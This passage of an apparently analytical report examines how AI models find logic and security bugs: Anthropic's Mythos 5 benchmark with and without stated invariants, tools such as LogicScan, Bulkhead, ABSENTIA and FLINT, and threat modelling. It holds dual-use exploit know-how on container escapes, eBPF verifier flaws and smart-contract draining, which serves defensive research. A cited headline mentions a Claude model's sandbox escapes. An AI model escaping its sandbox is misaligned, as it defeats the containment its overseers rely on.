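For code review, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bugs found is about 32% to 72% without the invariant and 77% to 99% with it. The intervals don't overlap, but both conditions used the same bugs, so a paired comparison is more informative. With the invariant, the model missed only one bug, so at most one bug was found without the invariant but missed with it. The model therefore either gained nine bugs and lost none, or gained ten and lost one. If the invariant made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 0.4% of the time in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

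The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least for bugs like these. However, the calculation treats the 21 bugs as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since 17 of them come from two projects.

Mythos 5 missed ten bugs in the blind reviews, and the invariant brought at least nine of them within reach. It could evidently follow the code well enough to construct an input that triggered them. A crude model separates the two steps:

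P(found) = P(the model infers the rule) × P(found once it knows the rule)

If a rule Mythos 5 infers is as useful as one the researchers supply, the code review results imply that 11/21 = P(infers) × 20/21, so Mythos 5 would have inferred the right rule for about 55% of the bugs.

That is probably too simple, because the invariant also showed the model where to look. The researchers supplied only the rule that each bug breaks, not a full specification of the program. A sentence about how SQLite should sort text, for example, would help the model recognize an error and also find the relevant part of a very large program. Li and colleagues' list of allocation functions had the same two effects. To separate them, researchers could hide the broken invariant among many that the code obeys, or name the right file and withhold the rule. Until somebody does this, the rise from 11 to 20 measures how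 much it helps to have the exact rule that a bug breaks, and a complete specification may help much less.

Counting the best of three runs also makes the method look more dependable than a single scan is. If each run finds a bug with probability q, three runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)³. If q were the same for every bug, finding 11 of 21 would mean a q of about 22%, and finding 20 of 21 would mean about 64%. Some bugs are surely easier to find than others, so the average chance of finding a bug in a single blind run was probably between 22% and 52%.

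Review found three more bugs than proofs did in the blind trials, and proofs found one more than review in the informed trials. With 21 bugs, both differences are well within chance. If review's lead in the blind trials is real, a plausible reason is that a proof has to start from a claim, and a model that hasn't guessed the rule will try to prove something else, whereas a reviewer may notice odd behaviour first and work out the rule afterwards.

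### Why the rule did little for fuzzing and symbolic execution

Fuzzing found one more bug with the invariant than without it. Before a fuzzer can use a rule written in words, someone has to turn it into an oracle, a check that a computer can run on any input. This is easy for a rule about the length of a headline, but much harder for "the query returns the right rows", because the check would have to work out the right rows itself.

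*Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in a Rust library that searches text for patterns. An old version sometimes returned the wrong match, and another developer's generic fuzzer missed the fault because it had no oracle to tell it which matches were wrong. The programmer matklad recommends writing a slow, simple version of the algorithm and comparing its answers with those of the fast one. A purpose-built fuzzer then found the fault and a second one. As matklad acknowledges, this is weak evidence, because it is easier to build a fuzzer for a bug one already knows. An entire conference talk, *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026), covers oracles for just one rule, that browsers must keep different websites separate.

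Even with a good check, the fuzzer has to generate an input that triggers the bug. SQLite's developers have fuzzed it for years, so its remaining bugs are probably hard for fuzzers to reach.

Mythos 5 may also have scored poorly partly because of its limited skill at fuzzing. Luu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models that had to write and test a version of zstd based on its published specification. When told to use fuzzing, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generated many worthless random inputs that mostly exercised the same code. GPT-6 Astra fuzzed in a more structured way and found nontrivial bugs. A later Claude model might likewise find more bugs by fuzzing than Mythos 5 did.

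*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) credits symbolic execution with 13 bugs, although the model found all 13 by reading the code and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. Symbolic execution struggles with large programs because the number of paths can double at every branch. A program with 40 independent branches has about a trillion paths, and loops add more.

The method also seems to have made Mythos 5 worse at reviewing code. In the informed trials, it found 20 bugs when it only had to review code and 13 when it also had to run an engine. In the blind trials, it found 11 and zero. Running the engine may have taken effort away from reading. Luu similarly found in an earlier round of tests that telling agents to test in a specific way mostly made their work worse, and Li and colleagues blamed rigid procedures for the poor results of specialised scanners.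 Such tools may still be useful to a model that can choose when to use them.

### Newer models and remembered bugs

Anthropic also ran blind code reviews with nine of its models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Opus 5.5 found 13. The highest score mentioned is 15, for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released this model in November 2026 and claimed it was better at finding vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the score rose from one to 15 in little more than a year. Neighbouring scores are too close to rank, and even the gap between Mythos 5, which found 11 bugs, and Mythos 5.2 could be due to chance.

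If the trend is real, newer models need the rule less often. But their training data may also cover more of the bugs. All the fixes are public, some date from 2016, and a model trained later is more likely to have seen the recent ones. Anthropic checked for this by asking each model about the 21 bugs without showing it any source code. According to Antipov, the newer models had memorized some of the old bugs, so memorization probably accounts for part of the rise.

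The check can also miss bugs the model remembers. A model may fail to recall a bug when asked about it but still recognise it when given the code, as Sonnet 5 seems to have done with a famous Linux function in Hu and colleagues' test.

A cleaner test uses bugs that became public after the models' training ended. In *Will It Mythos?*, the blogger swelljoe (2026) built a small benchmark of this kind from nine bugs that Mythos had discovered, all believed to be too recent to be in any tested model's training data. The benchmark has its own bias, because it includes only bugs that Mythos could find and that another Claude model could understand when pointed at them. It therefore leaves out bugs that both models would miss.

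Memory is less likely to explain the invariant's effect, since Mythos 5 had the same memory in both conditions, though the invariant might have helped it recall the bugs. The experiment also produced better evidence that the models can find bugs they have never read about. While searching the old versions of the four projects, they reported 316 distinct bugs that weren't among the 21. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them. Anthropic is reporting the other 127, which no model can have learned from a published fix. The projects' maintainers have yet to rule on these, and if they respond as curl's did, they will reject some.

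### New bugs in four other systems

Anthropic then turned the two better methods on current software. The table gives the invariant that the bugs in each system broke.

| System | Invariant | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS, a helper program for file management | An ordinary user can't change who owns the system's files | Code review | CVE-2026-43783, which Apple has fixed |
| Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips | The chip runs only firmware that it has checked | Code review | CVE-2026-11835, which the developers have fixed |
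| The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier | Every program the verifier accepts is safe to run in the kernel | Informal proofs | More than 100 bugs, including CVE-2026-98041; fixes are still coming out |
| The Rust compiler | Code that the compiler accepts as safe never uses invalid memory | Informal proofs | Several dozen bugs, some of them fixed |

Proofs worked on the two systems whose purpose is to enforce a rule. Developers of a verifier or a compiler already agree on its central invariant, which fits into one sentence, so what the model had to prove was clear from the start. This fits the benchmark, where proofs found all 21 bugs when the model had the invariant and eight when it didn't.

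The eBPF verifier shows how such an invariant works. eBPF lets people load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network packets. *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026) explains that the kernel originally checked every packet access while a filter ran. The verifier instead checks a program once, when the kernel loads it, by working out the range of values each variable could hold. Suppose a program reads a length from outside and stops if it is under 1 or over 8. The verifier can then record that the length is between 1 and 8 and allow the program to copy that many bytes into an 8-byte space.

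The check is sound only if the recorded range always contains the real value. For each variable r, at each point in every possible run,

min(r) ≤ actual value of r ≤ max(r)

If the range is too wide, the verifier only rejects some harmless programs, but if it is too narrow, the verifier may accept a program that reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. Yu gives an example from 2016, when the verifier kept a single range for numbers whose bits can be read as either negative or very large and positive. It could record a range of 0 to 1 for a variable that held −8. A redesign in 2017 gave each reading its own range.

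An attempted proof checks, for each of the verifier's operations, that ranges that are right before the operation are still right after it. If they aren't, the operation has a bug, and the failed step shows which values cause it. CVE-2026-98041 broke a closely related rule, about which pointers can be null. The verifier correctly assumed that a certain pointer is never null, but it also applied that assumption to a comparison of only 32 bits, where it doesn't hold. The bug had been in the kernel since 2020 and could have let someone with an ordinary account gain higher privileges.

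A five-line program exposes one of the Rust bugs. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, writes that the compiler accepts the program as safe code even though it uses memory after releasing it, and that developers traced the fault to a compiler version from April 2019. Such faults matter because, as Hellerstein explains, a language like Rust protects against memory bugs by refusing to compile programs that could have them, and every Rust program relies on that protection. Anthropic nevertheless classes the Rust findings as bugs, not vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. Rust's maintainers list about 178 similar issues as open, so they already knew of this kind of fault.

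The other findings also look like new instances of known classes. In Caliptra, someone could replace the firmware after the check and before the chip loaded it. Apple called the macOS fault a race condition, meaning the outcome depends on the timing of events. Neither is a memory error, so the memory protections in recent Apple hardware don't stop the macOS attack. But CWE has listed both race conditions and gaps between a check and a use for years.

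These searches had no patched version to compare against, so each finding needed another form of confirmation. For the Rust bug, a separate tool, Miri, detected the use of released memory. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, isn't a Rust expert, so he asked developers with that expertise to check the example before he filed it. He is holding back further candidates until people have checked them, to avoid flooding the maintainers.

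Without figures for rejected candidates, nobody can calculate a false discovery rate. An earlier project gives some idea of the risk of false reports. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer invariants from names, comments and documentation, then test them on many generated inputs. The agent produced 984 reports. The researchers examined 50 and judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting. Among the reports that a model ranked highest, those shares rose to 86% and 81%.

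One of the agent's mistakes came from relying on the seemingly indisputable invariant that Easter falls on a Sunday. It reported that a date library sometimes gives a different day, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function supports more than one calendar. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code makes an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide what the correct rule is. A wrongly guessed rule would only have wasted some of the 1,000 inputs in Anthropic's benchmark, but in a live project it leads to a false report that a maintainer has to read.

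### What the 21 bugs leave out

All four projects in the benchmark turn an input into an output, and the correct output is usually a matter of fact. For example, the PNG standard defines which image a PNG file encodes. A capable model could infer many of the rules for correct output from general knowledge about file formats and databases. Rules about who may see or change something instead depend on what an organisation wants, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can infer them. The macOS finding shows that a model sometimes can, but that violation was clear because almost no computer should let ordinary users change the ownership of system files.

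Each bug also had to visibly change a single program's output or return value. This excludes bugs that leak a secret through timing, for instance.

None of the 21 is clearly an architectural flaw. The scoring method could handle a simple one. In the bank with two services, a request for someone else's account returns that person's details before the repair and a refusal afterwards, so the grader would see different outputs and record a hit. The benchmark contains no case like this because each of its targets is a single component. The method would not work for a flaw that requires a redesign. If the engineers changed how the services communicate, almost any request would produce a different output after the repair, so a difference would no longer show that the model had found the flaw.

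Among the new findings, the Caliptra bug comes closest to being architectural. It arises between checking and loading, two steps that may each work as written, and it matters when another part of the chip is already compromised. It is an implementation bug if changing a few lines in the loading routine is enough to fix it. But if the designers had to change which parts of the chip can write to that memory, the flaw is in how those parts trust each other. In that case, a model found an architectural flaw by reading code, without being told the rule it breaks.

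## Inferring a system's security rules from similar systems

Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many logic bugs in code review when Anthropic's researchers told it which rule each one broke. The researchers could identify the rules only because they already knew the bugs. On unexamined software, a tool has to get the rules another way, and several tools from 2026 try to infer them from other programs, past vulnerabilities or the rest of the application.

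Smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, suit this approach because many of them do nearly the same job and have public code.

### Why older tools missed most contract bugs

*Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 516 contract bugs from 2021 and 2022, most of them from public auditing contests. A remote attacker could exploit 385 of them. The researchers compared these with the kinds of bug that 37 published tools could detect, and judged that none of the tools could detect about 80% of them, even if each tool worked perfectly. They also ran two of the tools, which found none of the bugs in that 80%.

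Zhang and colleagues attribute the missed bugs to a lack of oracles, the checks a tool uses to detect wrong behavior. Of the 37 tools, 35 relied on simple general checks or on handwritten rules for one project. These miss many contract vulnerabilities, which are often logic bugs because a wrong total in a contract usually means that somebody loses money. The missed bugs seem to have been about as easy for people to find as the bugs that tools could in principle detect. In the contests, 54% of the missed bugs had a single finder, compared with 52% of the detectable ones.

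The study gives two figures for how many of the missed bugs are specific to one project. The figure in its introduction is 40%, but a later finding is that 85% belong to categories that aren't project-specific. The difference seems to come from accounting errors, which are mistakes in a contract's own financial formula. Another contract's rules are unlikely to reveal a mistake in a formula that only one project uses.

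### How LogicScan learns a check from other contracts

Euler Finance, a lending service, lost about $197 million in March 2023. Its borrowers had to leave assets as collateral to cover their debts. One function let users donate some of their collateral to the service's reserves. It checked that they had enough to give, but not that the remainder still covered what they owed. Other lending contracts make the missing check when a user withdraws collateral.

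*LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding such omissions by comparison. The tool uses 43,749 long-lived, busy contracts, selected from 817,772 on the Ethereum blockchain on the assumption that heavy use had exposed their mistakes. It sorts them into categories by words in their names, such as "Pool" or "Vault". For each public function, a small language model writes a one-sentence description and lists the explicit checks the function makes before acting. A separate program compares the number of listed checks with the number in the code, which catches some checks that the model made up.

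To audit a new contract, LogicScan describes each of its functions in the same way. It then retrieves up to five functions from the same category with the most similar descriptions, discarding any with a similarity score below 80%. Checks that appear in most of the retrieved functions become the expected rules. A larger language model then decides whether the new function enforces each rule, even if in a different form.

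The researchers tested LogicScan on 70 flawed functions from contracts that had suffered attacks and on 134 from audit contests.

| Tool | Found of 70 (attacked contracts) | Found of 134 (audit contests) | False reports on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicScan | 66 | 111 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 43 | 52 | 423 |
| GPTScan (language model with static analysis) | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| ZepScope (conventional analyser) | 4 | 1 | 480 |
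| Slither (conventional analyser) | 1 | 0 | 626 |

GPTScan ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so GPT-5.2 is the more useful comparison. GPT-5.2's hits and misses on the contest set total only 116, which suggests that 18 cases went unscored. Even if it had found all 18, LogicScan would still lead 111 to 70.

Other features of the test probably inflate LogicScan's results. The attacks were public, and some of the peers may have added a check because of an attack in the benchmark. Using only peers that predate each attack would remove that advantage. Scoring is also by function, so a report may count as a hit if it names the right function for the wrong reason. That might partly explain how LogicScan, which looks for missing checks, found 83% of the contest flaws, even though accounting errors were the largest group in Zhang and colleagues' sample from the same contest platform.

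LogicScan examines one function call at a time, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it misses small rounding errors that an attacker can accumulate over many steps. Other methods also miss errors in formulas. Compound, another lending service, lost over $80 million through a faulty interest calculation that nine audits and formal verification had missed.

### One inference and two ways to break it

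Suppose a new lending contract has a donation function like Euler's, and LogicScan retrieves five peers that also reduce a user's collateral. With five peers, a check needs three votes to become a rule.

| Check before reducing collateral | Peers that make it | Becomes a rule? | Present in the new function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has at least this much collateral | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The debt is at most 80% of the remaining collateral | 4 | Yes | No |
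| The user isn't on a block list | 1 | No | No |

The tool reports the missing debt check. The report is correct, as a user with 100 coins of collateral and a debt of 70 can show by donating 40. The user has enough coins, so the donation succeeds, but the debt is now larger than the 60 coins that remain. The missing rule is

debt ≤ 0.8 × (collateral − amount)

and here 70 is more than 0.8 × 60 = 48. Nobody had to write this rule down for the new contract.

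The inference fails if most of the peers share the flaw. If only two of the five make the debt check, the vote discards it, and a new function without the check looks normal. Suppose each peer has a 20% chance of lacking the check, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five lack it is then about 6%. But if all five are copies of one original, they all have the check or all lack it, and the chance is 20%. Choosing old, busy contracts helps with known attacks, because a contract with a well-known hole is unlikely to stay busy. It helps much less with a new class of vulnerability, since developers don't deliberately guard against an attack that nobody has described. LogicScan could catch such a vulnerability only if most of the peers were safe for some other reason.

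The inference fails in a different way when a design is new. For example, a contract might let two people put up collateral for a joint loan and record the debt under the group. Each deposits 100 coins, and together they owe 120. If one of them tries to withdraw all 100, the contract should refuse, because the remaining 100 coins don't cover the debt. No other contract offers joint loans. If the closest functions score below 80% for similarity, LogicScan has nothing to compare. If ordinary withdrawal functions score above 80%, the result may be worse, because LogicScan infers a rule from them about each user's own debt. The new contract enforces that rule, but the withdrawal still passes because the person withdrawing has no debt of their own.

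This flaw is architectural. The withdrawal code works as written, but the records of who owes each debt no longer match the records of whose collateral secures it.

Safe new designs cause the opposite error, false reports. Of LogicScan's 75 false reports, 38 came from legitimate departures from the usual design, and another 13 came from functions whose callers had already made the check. In one case, LogicScan flagged a contract that let owners of a digital token name themselves as their own agents, which was harmless but which most contracts for that type of token prevent. Gao and colleagues argue that such reports still deserve an auditor's attention. That may be true, but the auditor then has to work out what the rule should be, which the tool was supposed to do.

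### Using past container escapes as the rule

Some software has no peers useful for inferring its security rules. A container gives a program its own view of the file system to keep it from touching the rest of the machine, called the host. Tools on the host must still copy files in and out of the container, using high privileges. If such a tool carelessly follows a path that the container controls, it may open a host file instead, letting the program escape its isolation.

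*Bulkhead* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) argues that comparing systems works badly for container tools because they do different jobs through different interfaces. Even identical code can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Docker, for example, uses the same routine to copy files within a container and between a container and the host, but only the second use exposes the host.

Bulkhead therefore takes its rules from past CVEs. It sorts the CVEs by whether the fault occurs before the container starts or while it runs, and by the type of mistake. The host tool either follows a path outside the permitted area, or checks a path and uses it later, when the container may have changed where it leads. This gives four patterns, each recording what needs protection, who controls the path, the order of checks and uses, and what an attacker must be able to do. The patterns don't name particular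 functions, so they can apply to unfamiliar code.

To choose the code, Bulkhead searches a project's documentation and source for features that handle files across the boundary. For each feature, it identifies the input that the container controls and the privileged operation at the other end. It traces forwards from the input and backwards from the operation, and keeps the code where the two traces overlap. This resembles a conventional analyser's search from source to sink, except that a language model interprets the steps and matches them to a pattern. The model can't add a connection that the program graph lacks. Bulkhead then tries to confirm each candidate by demonstrating the escape in an isolated test.

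The researchers tested it on 68 features, 25 of which contained a CVE disclosed after GPT-5.1's training data ended. They built the patterns only from earlier cases.

| Scanner | Found of 25 | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bulkhead with GPT-5.1 | 23 | 5 |
| Bulkhead without its search for risky features | 19 | 15 |
| Bulkhead without the traced code path | 13 | 12 |
| Bulkhead without the patterns | 8 | 11 |
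| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.3 | 11 | 8 |
| Antaeus, another AI scanner, with GPT-5.1 | 8 | 12 |

Removing the patterns hurt results the most, so the security knowledge mattered more than the choice of code, although both mattered a great deal. The two agents received a description of the kind of flaw to look for, but not Bulkhead's patterns. Giving Codex the four patterns would show how much of Bulkhead's lead depends on the rest of its procedure.

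Bulkhead also scanned 82 current projects. It examined 271 features, reported 35 candidates and confirmed 20 vulnerabilities in 18 projects. Three of the vulnerabilities have CVEs so far. One was in OpenHands, which runs AI agents in containers, so the patterns also worked on a newer kind of product. But all 20 are new instances of the class that the patterns describe. Like the variant search in the Mythos scan of curl, the method derives its rule from previously vulnerable systems, and it can't recognise an escape that works on a different principle.

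### When written hints help and when they mislead

In July 2026, Cázares tested simpler hints in *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent*, giving a model short sheets describing what a type of fault looks like and what harmless code resembles it. The study covered hard-coded passwords, which are visible in the text of the code; access-control flaws, where a user can open another user's record; and repeated database queries, where a program queries its database again for every item in a list, a pattern that appears only at run time. The last is a performance problem, not a vulnerability. The table gives recall without and with the hints.

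| Fault | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded passwords | 100% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 100% → 90% |
| Access control | 90% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Repeated database queries | 20% → 100% | 93% → 100% | 67% → 100% |

The hints produced one large gain, for GPT-OSS-120B on the run-time pattern. On access control, they apparently helped that model find one more flaw out of ten and Llama find two more. Gemma had no room to improve, and timeouts left it with only seven of the 20 access-control samples when it had the hints. Another model wrote all of the test code, and a short synthetic sample has to contain whatever makes it vulnerable, whereas in a real application the missing check might belong in another file.

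When Cázares tested the hints on real code, with 30 samples each of SQL injection and path traversal, every model's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell on both. GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 62% to 49% on SQL injection, and revising the sheet to correct its errors lowered the score further, to 42%. The models often raised false alarms about database commands built from harmless parts, such as table names chosen by the developers. The study didn't test access control on real code, so it can't show whether the small gains in that category would carry over.

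Bulkhead's patterns may have worked better because they came from real vulnerabilities and describe who controls a path and who uses it, while Cázares based the hints on synthetic examples of what faulty code looks like. Bulkhead also gave its model the relevant code path, so the studies differ in more than hint quality.

### Agents that look for missing access checks

Two larger tests from late 2026 used real access-control flaws. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 published flaws from 25 web applications. The paper gives the example of a function that returns an invoice to any logged-in user who enters its number, which is a flaw only if users aren't meant to share invoices.

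The tool ABSENTIA first maps an application's routes, the addresses where it accepts requests. An agent then takes one route at a time and lists the rules the route should obey, such as "only the owning account can read an invoice". It looks for the code that enforces each rule and tries to describe a request that the code would accept but the rule forbids. The agent infers the rules from the application's code and data, and probably also from the many similar applications in its training data.

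ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, and for 17 of them, it stopped reporting the flaw once the developers fixed it. CodeQL and Semgrep found none, although Semgrep issued 6,398 warnings. An agent that ran on the same model and searched freely found three. It used an average of 59 of its 200 available turns, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the job finished.

Most of the improvement came from visiting every route. The tool still found 18 flaws when it searched route by route without stating rules. Stating the rules cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77. A model acting as judge rated the reports as more accurate when the rules were stated, but a human reviewer confirmed about the same share of reports with the rules (42%) as without them (43%).

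This seems to conflict with how much a stated rule helped Mythos 5, but in that case the researchers supplied the correct rule. ABSENTIA's agent has to work out the rule itself in either version, so asking it to write the rule down gives it no new information. Ownership is also an easy rule to guess.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, tested agents on 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, and told them which endpoint (the function that handles a request) to examine. Running the same inexpensive DeepSeek model, Claude Code flagged 92% of the vulnerable versions and 12% of the fixed ones, while Codex flagged 97% and 23%. The models and flaws differ from those in Duarte and colleagues' test, and some of the fixes may have been in the DeepSeek model's training data. Still, the contrast with three out of 30 suggests agents can often recognise a missing check once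 they are looking at the right function.

Yang and colleagues' own tool, FLINT, starts from a fixed rule instead of inferring one. The rule is that whenever a request selects a record, there must be a check that the user is allowed to use it. A language model identifies the code that appears to make this check, and a conventional program then verifies that the code restricts access. In one application, the code checked whether the user could delete an access token but described the token as the user's own, so the check always passed. FLINT separated fewer pairs than the agents, 63% against 80% and 74%, mainly because it often failed to recognise a valid repair. The researchers still used it to find 112 previously unreported vulnerabilities in 44 applications, and they confirmed each vulnerability with a working demonstration. In 41 of the vulnerabilities the code checked the wrong object,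 and in 40 there was no check.

FLINT also compares endpoints within an application, which is LogicScan's idea on a smaller scale. It reports an endpoint if at least two others that handle the same type of record make a stronger check. One of the 112 findings came from this comparison. In a plugin for the messaging program Mattermost, the functions for deleting and editing a comment checked that the user owned it, but the function for restoring a deleted comment didn't.

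The comparison added so little partly because neighbouring functions tend to share mistakes. In files with a known vulnerability, the researchers read 37 functions that FLINT had flagged with most confidence, and 24 of them had the same vulnerability. A majority vote among such neighbours could have classed the flaw as correct. FLINT caught these 24 functions because its fixed rule doesn't depend on what the neighbours do, but the same rule will raise false alarms about records that are meant to be public.

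Neither test covers a case like the bank with two services. Each flaw in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark lies in a single request handler, and none requires an attacker to combine two routes. Many of the repairs add or correct one check, so these flaws are closer to implementation bugs than to faults in a system's architecture.

### What documentation and developers can add

Documentation can contain rules that no similar system has. *SmartInv* (2024) describes a tool that infers contract invariants from natural language as well as code. The tool reported 119 new vulnerabilities in 89,621 contracts, and developers confirmed five as high severity. Documentation also helped Bulkhead. According to the manual for nerdctl, a container tool, its copy command is only for containers the user trusts. Fan and colleagues note that a reader couldn't reliably infer this assumption from the file operations.

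That example also shows the limits of documentation. A scanner that relies on the developers' promises in the manual will treat copying from a hostile container as misuse, not as a flaw, but people may still use the command with untrusted containers.

Other documents often omit the relevant rule. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a tool that blocks unauthorised requests to a running application. The tool can generate a policy from the formal description of the application's interface or from its traffic, but to stop one user from opening another's record, it also needs data on who owns each record. An interface description may specify that invoices have numbers and that users must log in, but not whether users share invoices. Tests are another possible source, but *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), which studied 46 flaws in six applications, reports that built-in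 test suites rarely exercise the operations and user roles involved.

Writing a rule down could also stop developers from breaking it later. Developers of runc, a program that starts containers, fixed a fault in how it attached folders (CVE-2019-19921). In 2021, they accidentally reintroduced the fault while changing the same code to fix another vulnerability. Its return was not disclosed until 2023. A scanner could have checked the new code against a rule written down after the first fix.

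Developers could answer many of the remaining questions. The applications in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark have a median of 220 routes, which is too many to ask about one by one, but they probably have far fewer types of record. A question such as "Who may read an invoice?" needs only one answer for the whole application. Neither Duarte and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested how much such answers would help a scanner.

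The wording of the question would matter. If asked whether the system checks account ownership, both of the bank's engineering teams would say yes, because each believes the other service does it. If asked who may see an account, both would correctly answer "its owner", and a scanner with access to both services could then look for the check. The joint loan's designers may never have considered what happens when one borrower withdraws. They would have to work out the rule before giving it to a tool, which is part of threat modeling.

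## Reviewing a design instead of its code

An architectural flaw lies in how a system's parts fit together, so people might find it more easily by studying the design than by reading the code. McGraw argued this in 2008, mostly from his own experience, but few researchers have tested it. The closest evidence from before current AI scanners comes from two comparisons of security techniques on medical-record software.

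### Older tests on medical-record software

Austin's 2011 *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* describes a study of OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR, two web applications that store patients' records. Austin and Laurie Williams ran a conventional analyser on the code and an automated attack tool against the running software. Testers also attacked both systems by hand without a plan. As a fourth technique, the study used the results of 137 manual tests that Williams and another colleague had planned from written requirements.

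*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical-record system with about four million lines of code. Four graduate students spent a combined eleven months full time and twenty months part time on the study, which also used coursework from a university security class.

| Technique | Found in OpenEMR and Tolven | Hours of work | Found in OpenMRS | Of these, "Insecure Design" | Found per hour in OpenMRS |
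|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual tests | 100 | about 74 | 37 | 7 | 0.69 |
| Unplanned manual tests | 12 | 45 | 185 | 26 | 2.22 |
| Automated attack tools | 732 | 11 | 23 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Conventional analysers | 1,371 | 58 | 823 | 36 | 1.17 |

The hours exclude unattended scanning, and the rates in the last column come from class exercises. Some of the large differences between the studies have simple explanations. For example, 62 students did the unplanned testing of OpenMRS. The attack tools also raised about 34 genuine alerts for each vulnerability in OpenMRS, and Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier study counted alerts rather than vulnerabilities.

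Austin classed 83 of the 100 failures in the planned tests as design flaws, and the conventional analyser found none of those 83. Unplanned testing found one design flaw, which let a user upload a malicious file. A 2013 follow-up, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system, PatientOS, and again concluded that planned manual tests find the most design flaws and analysers find the most implementation bugs.

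However, 66 of the 83 design flaws were failures to properly log what a user had done. According to Elder and colleagues, 58 of the 137 planned tests concerned logging, so the plan largely determined the result. The testers had the rule in writing, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's informed trials. Each failed test also counted as a separate flaw, although one missing logging mechanism could cause many failures.

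Elder and colleagues sorted their own findings by the OWASP Top 10, which has a category called "Insecure Design". The analysers reported the most vulnerabilities in this category, 36, but only eight of them were among the more severe, the same number as from unplanned testing. When the older results for all three systems were sorted the same way, the planned tests had four cases of insecure design and the analysers had 124. The missing audit records had moved to a category for logging failures. About 119 of the analysers' 124 cases seem to be hidden form fields, values that a web page sends back without displaying and that a user can alter.

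The same findings can therefore support opposite conclusions about which technique is better at finding design flaws. The techniques' findings overlap little whichever labels are used. In OpenMRS, the analysers found only one of the vulnerabilities that the other techniques found. That is a good reason to use several techniques. But both studies tested finished software and neither included a review of a design document, so they don't show how well design review works.

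### How threat modelling works

Teams can use threat modelling to review a design methodically before anyone writes code. The team diagrams the system's components and the data that moves between them, then marks each trust boundary, where data or requests pass between parts with different levels of trust. At each boundary, the team asks what an attacker could do and records the checks that would prevent it.

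Many teams use a list of prompts for the third step. STRIDE, a common one, covers six threats: pretending to be someone else, altering data, denying an action afterwards, exposing information, stopping a service from working, and gaining extra privileges.

In a hypothetical password-reset service, a customer enters an email address. The reset service creates a random token, stores it with the account and has an outside company email a link containing the token. When someone opens the link and chooses a new password, the reset service tells the account service to change it, then asks the login service to sign that person in.

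| Crossing | What an attacker could do | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to reset service | Try many addresses to learn who has an account | Give every address the same reply, and limit requests |
| Reset service to the customer's mailbox | Find an old message and use its link | Make each link expire quickly and work only once |
| Browser back to reset service | Use a token for one account to change another | Take the account from the stored token, not from the request |
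| Reset service to account service | Stay signed in after the real customer resets the password | End all existing sessions when the password changes |
| Reset service to login service | Use a reset to avoid part of the normal login | Require the same proof of identity as a normal login |

The first four checks are fairly standard, and a programmer could add most of them in one place. The last row contains an architectural flaw if customers normally need a code from their phone to log in. The reset service checks only that someone can read the customer's email. The login service then signs that person in without a code, because it relies on the reset service to identify the customer. Each service meets its specification, but an attacker who has broken into the customer's mailbox can get into the account without the phone.

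The designers could make the login service ask for the code after a reset, or stop the reset service from signing anyone in. They would also have to decide how to handle customers who have lost both their password and their phone. As with the bank's two services, tools that apply only general rules would miss the flaw. A reviewer can find it by asking what the login service assumes about the person and who has checked that assumption.

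The method depends heavily on what the drawing includes. If support staff can change a customer's email address over the phone, but nobody draws the support desk, the drawing has no crossing that would lead a reviewer to ask about it. The prompts cover nearly any harm, but they don't identify the mechanism behind it. Before anyone had described HTTP desync, a reviewer could have asked whether an attacker could alter a request without thinking to ask whether two servers would interpret the request as ending at the same point.

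### Comparing models' threats with experts' lists

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 100 designs for systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. Security engineers drafted the designs with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and pairs of engineers wrote a threat model for each. The dataset took over 2,500 hours of expert work. The designs' faults range from storage that anyone can read to "flat" trust boundaries, where parts that should be separate trust each other.

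The models received the code that sets up each system, with or without a second piece of code that draws its architecture diagram. Munshi and colleagues then calculated

score = experts' threats that the model matched / all of the experts' threats

for three lists of threat categories, and computed similar scores for CWE entries and for the AWS services that each threat affects. GPT-4.1 had the highest score on every list when it received the diagram code and three worked examples.

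| What the model had to match | Possible answers | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|---|
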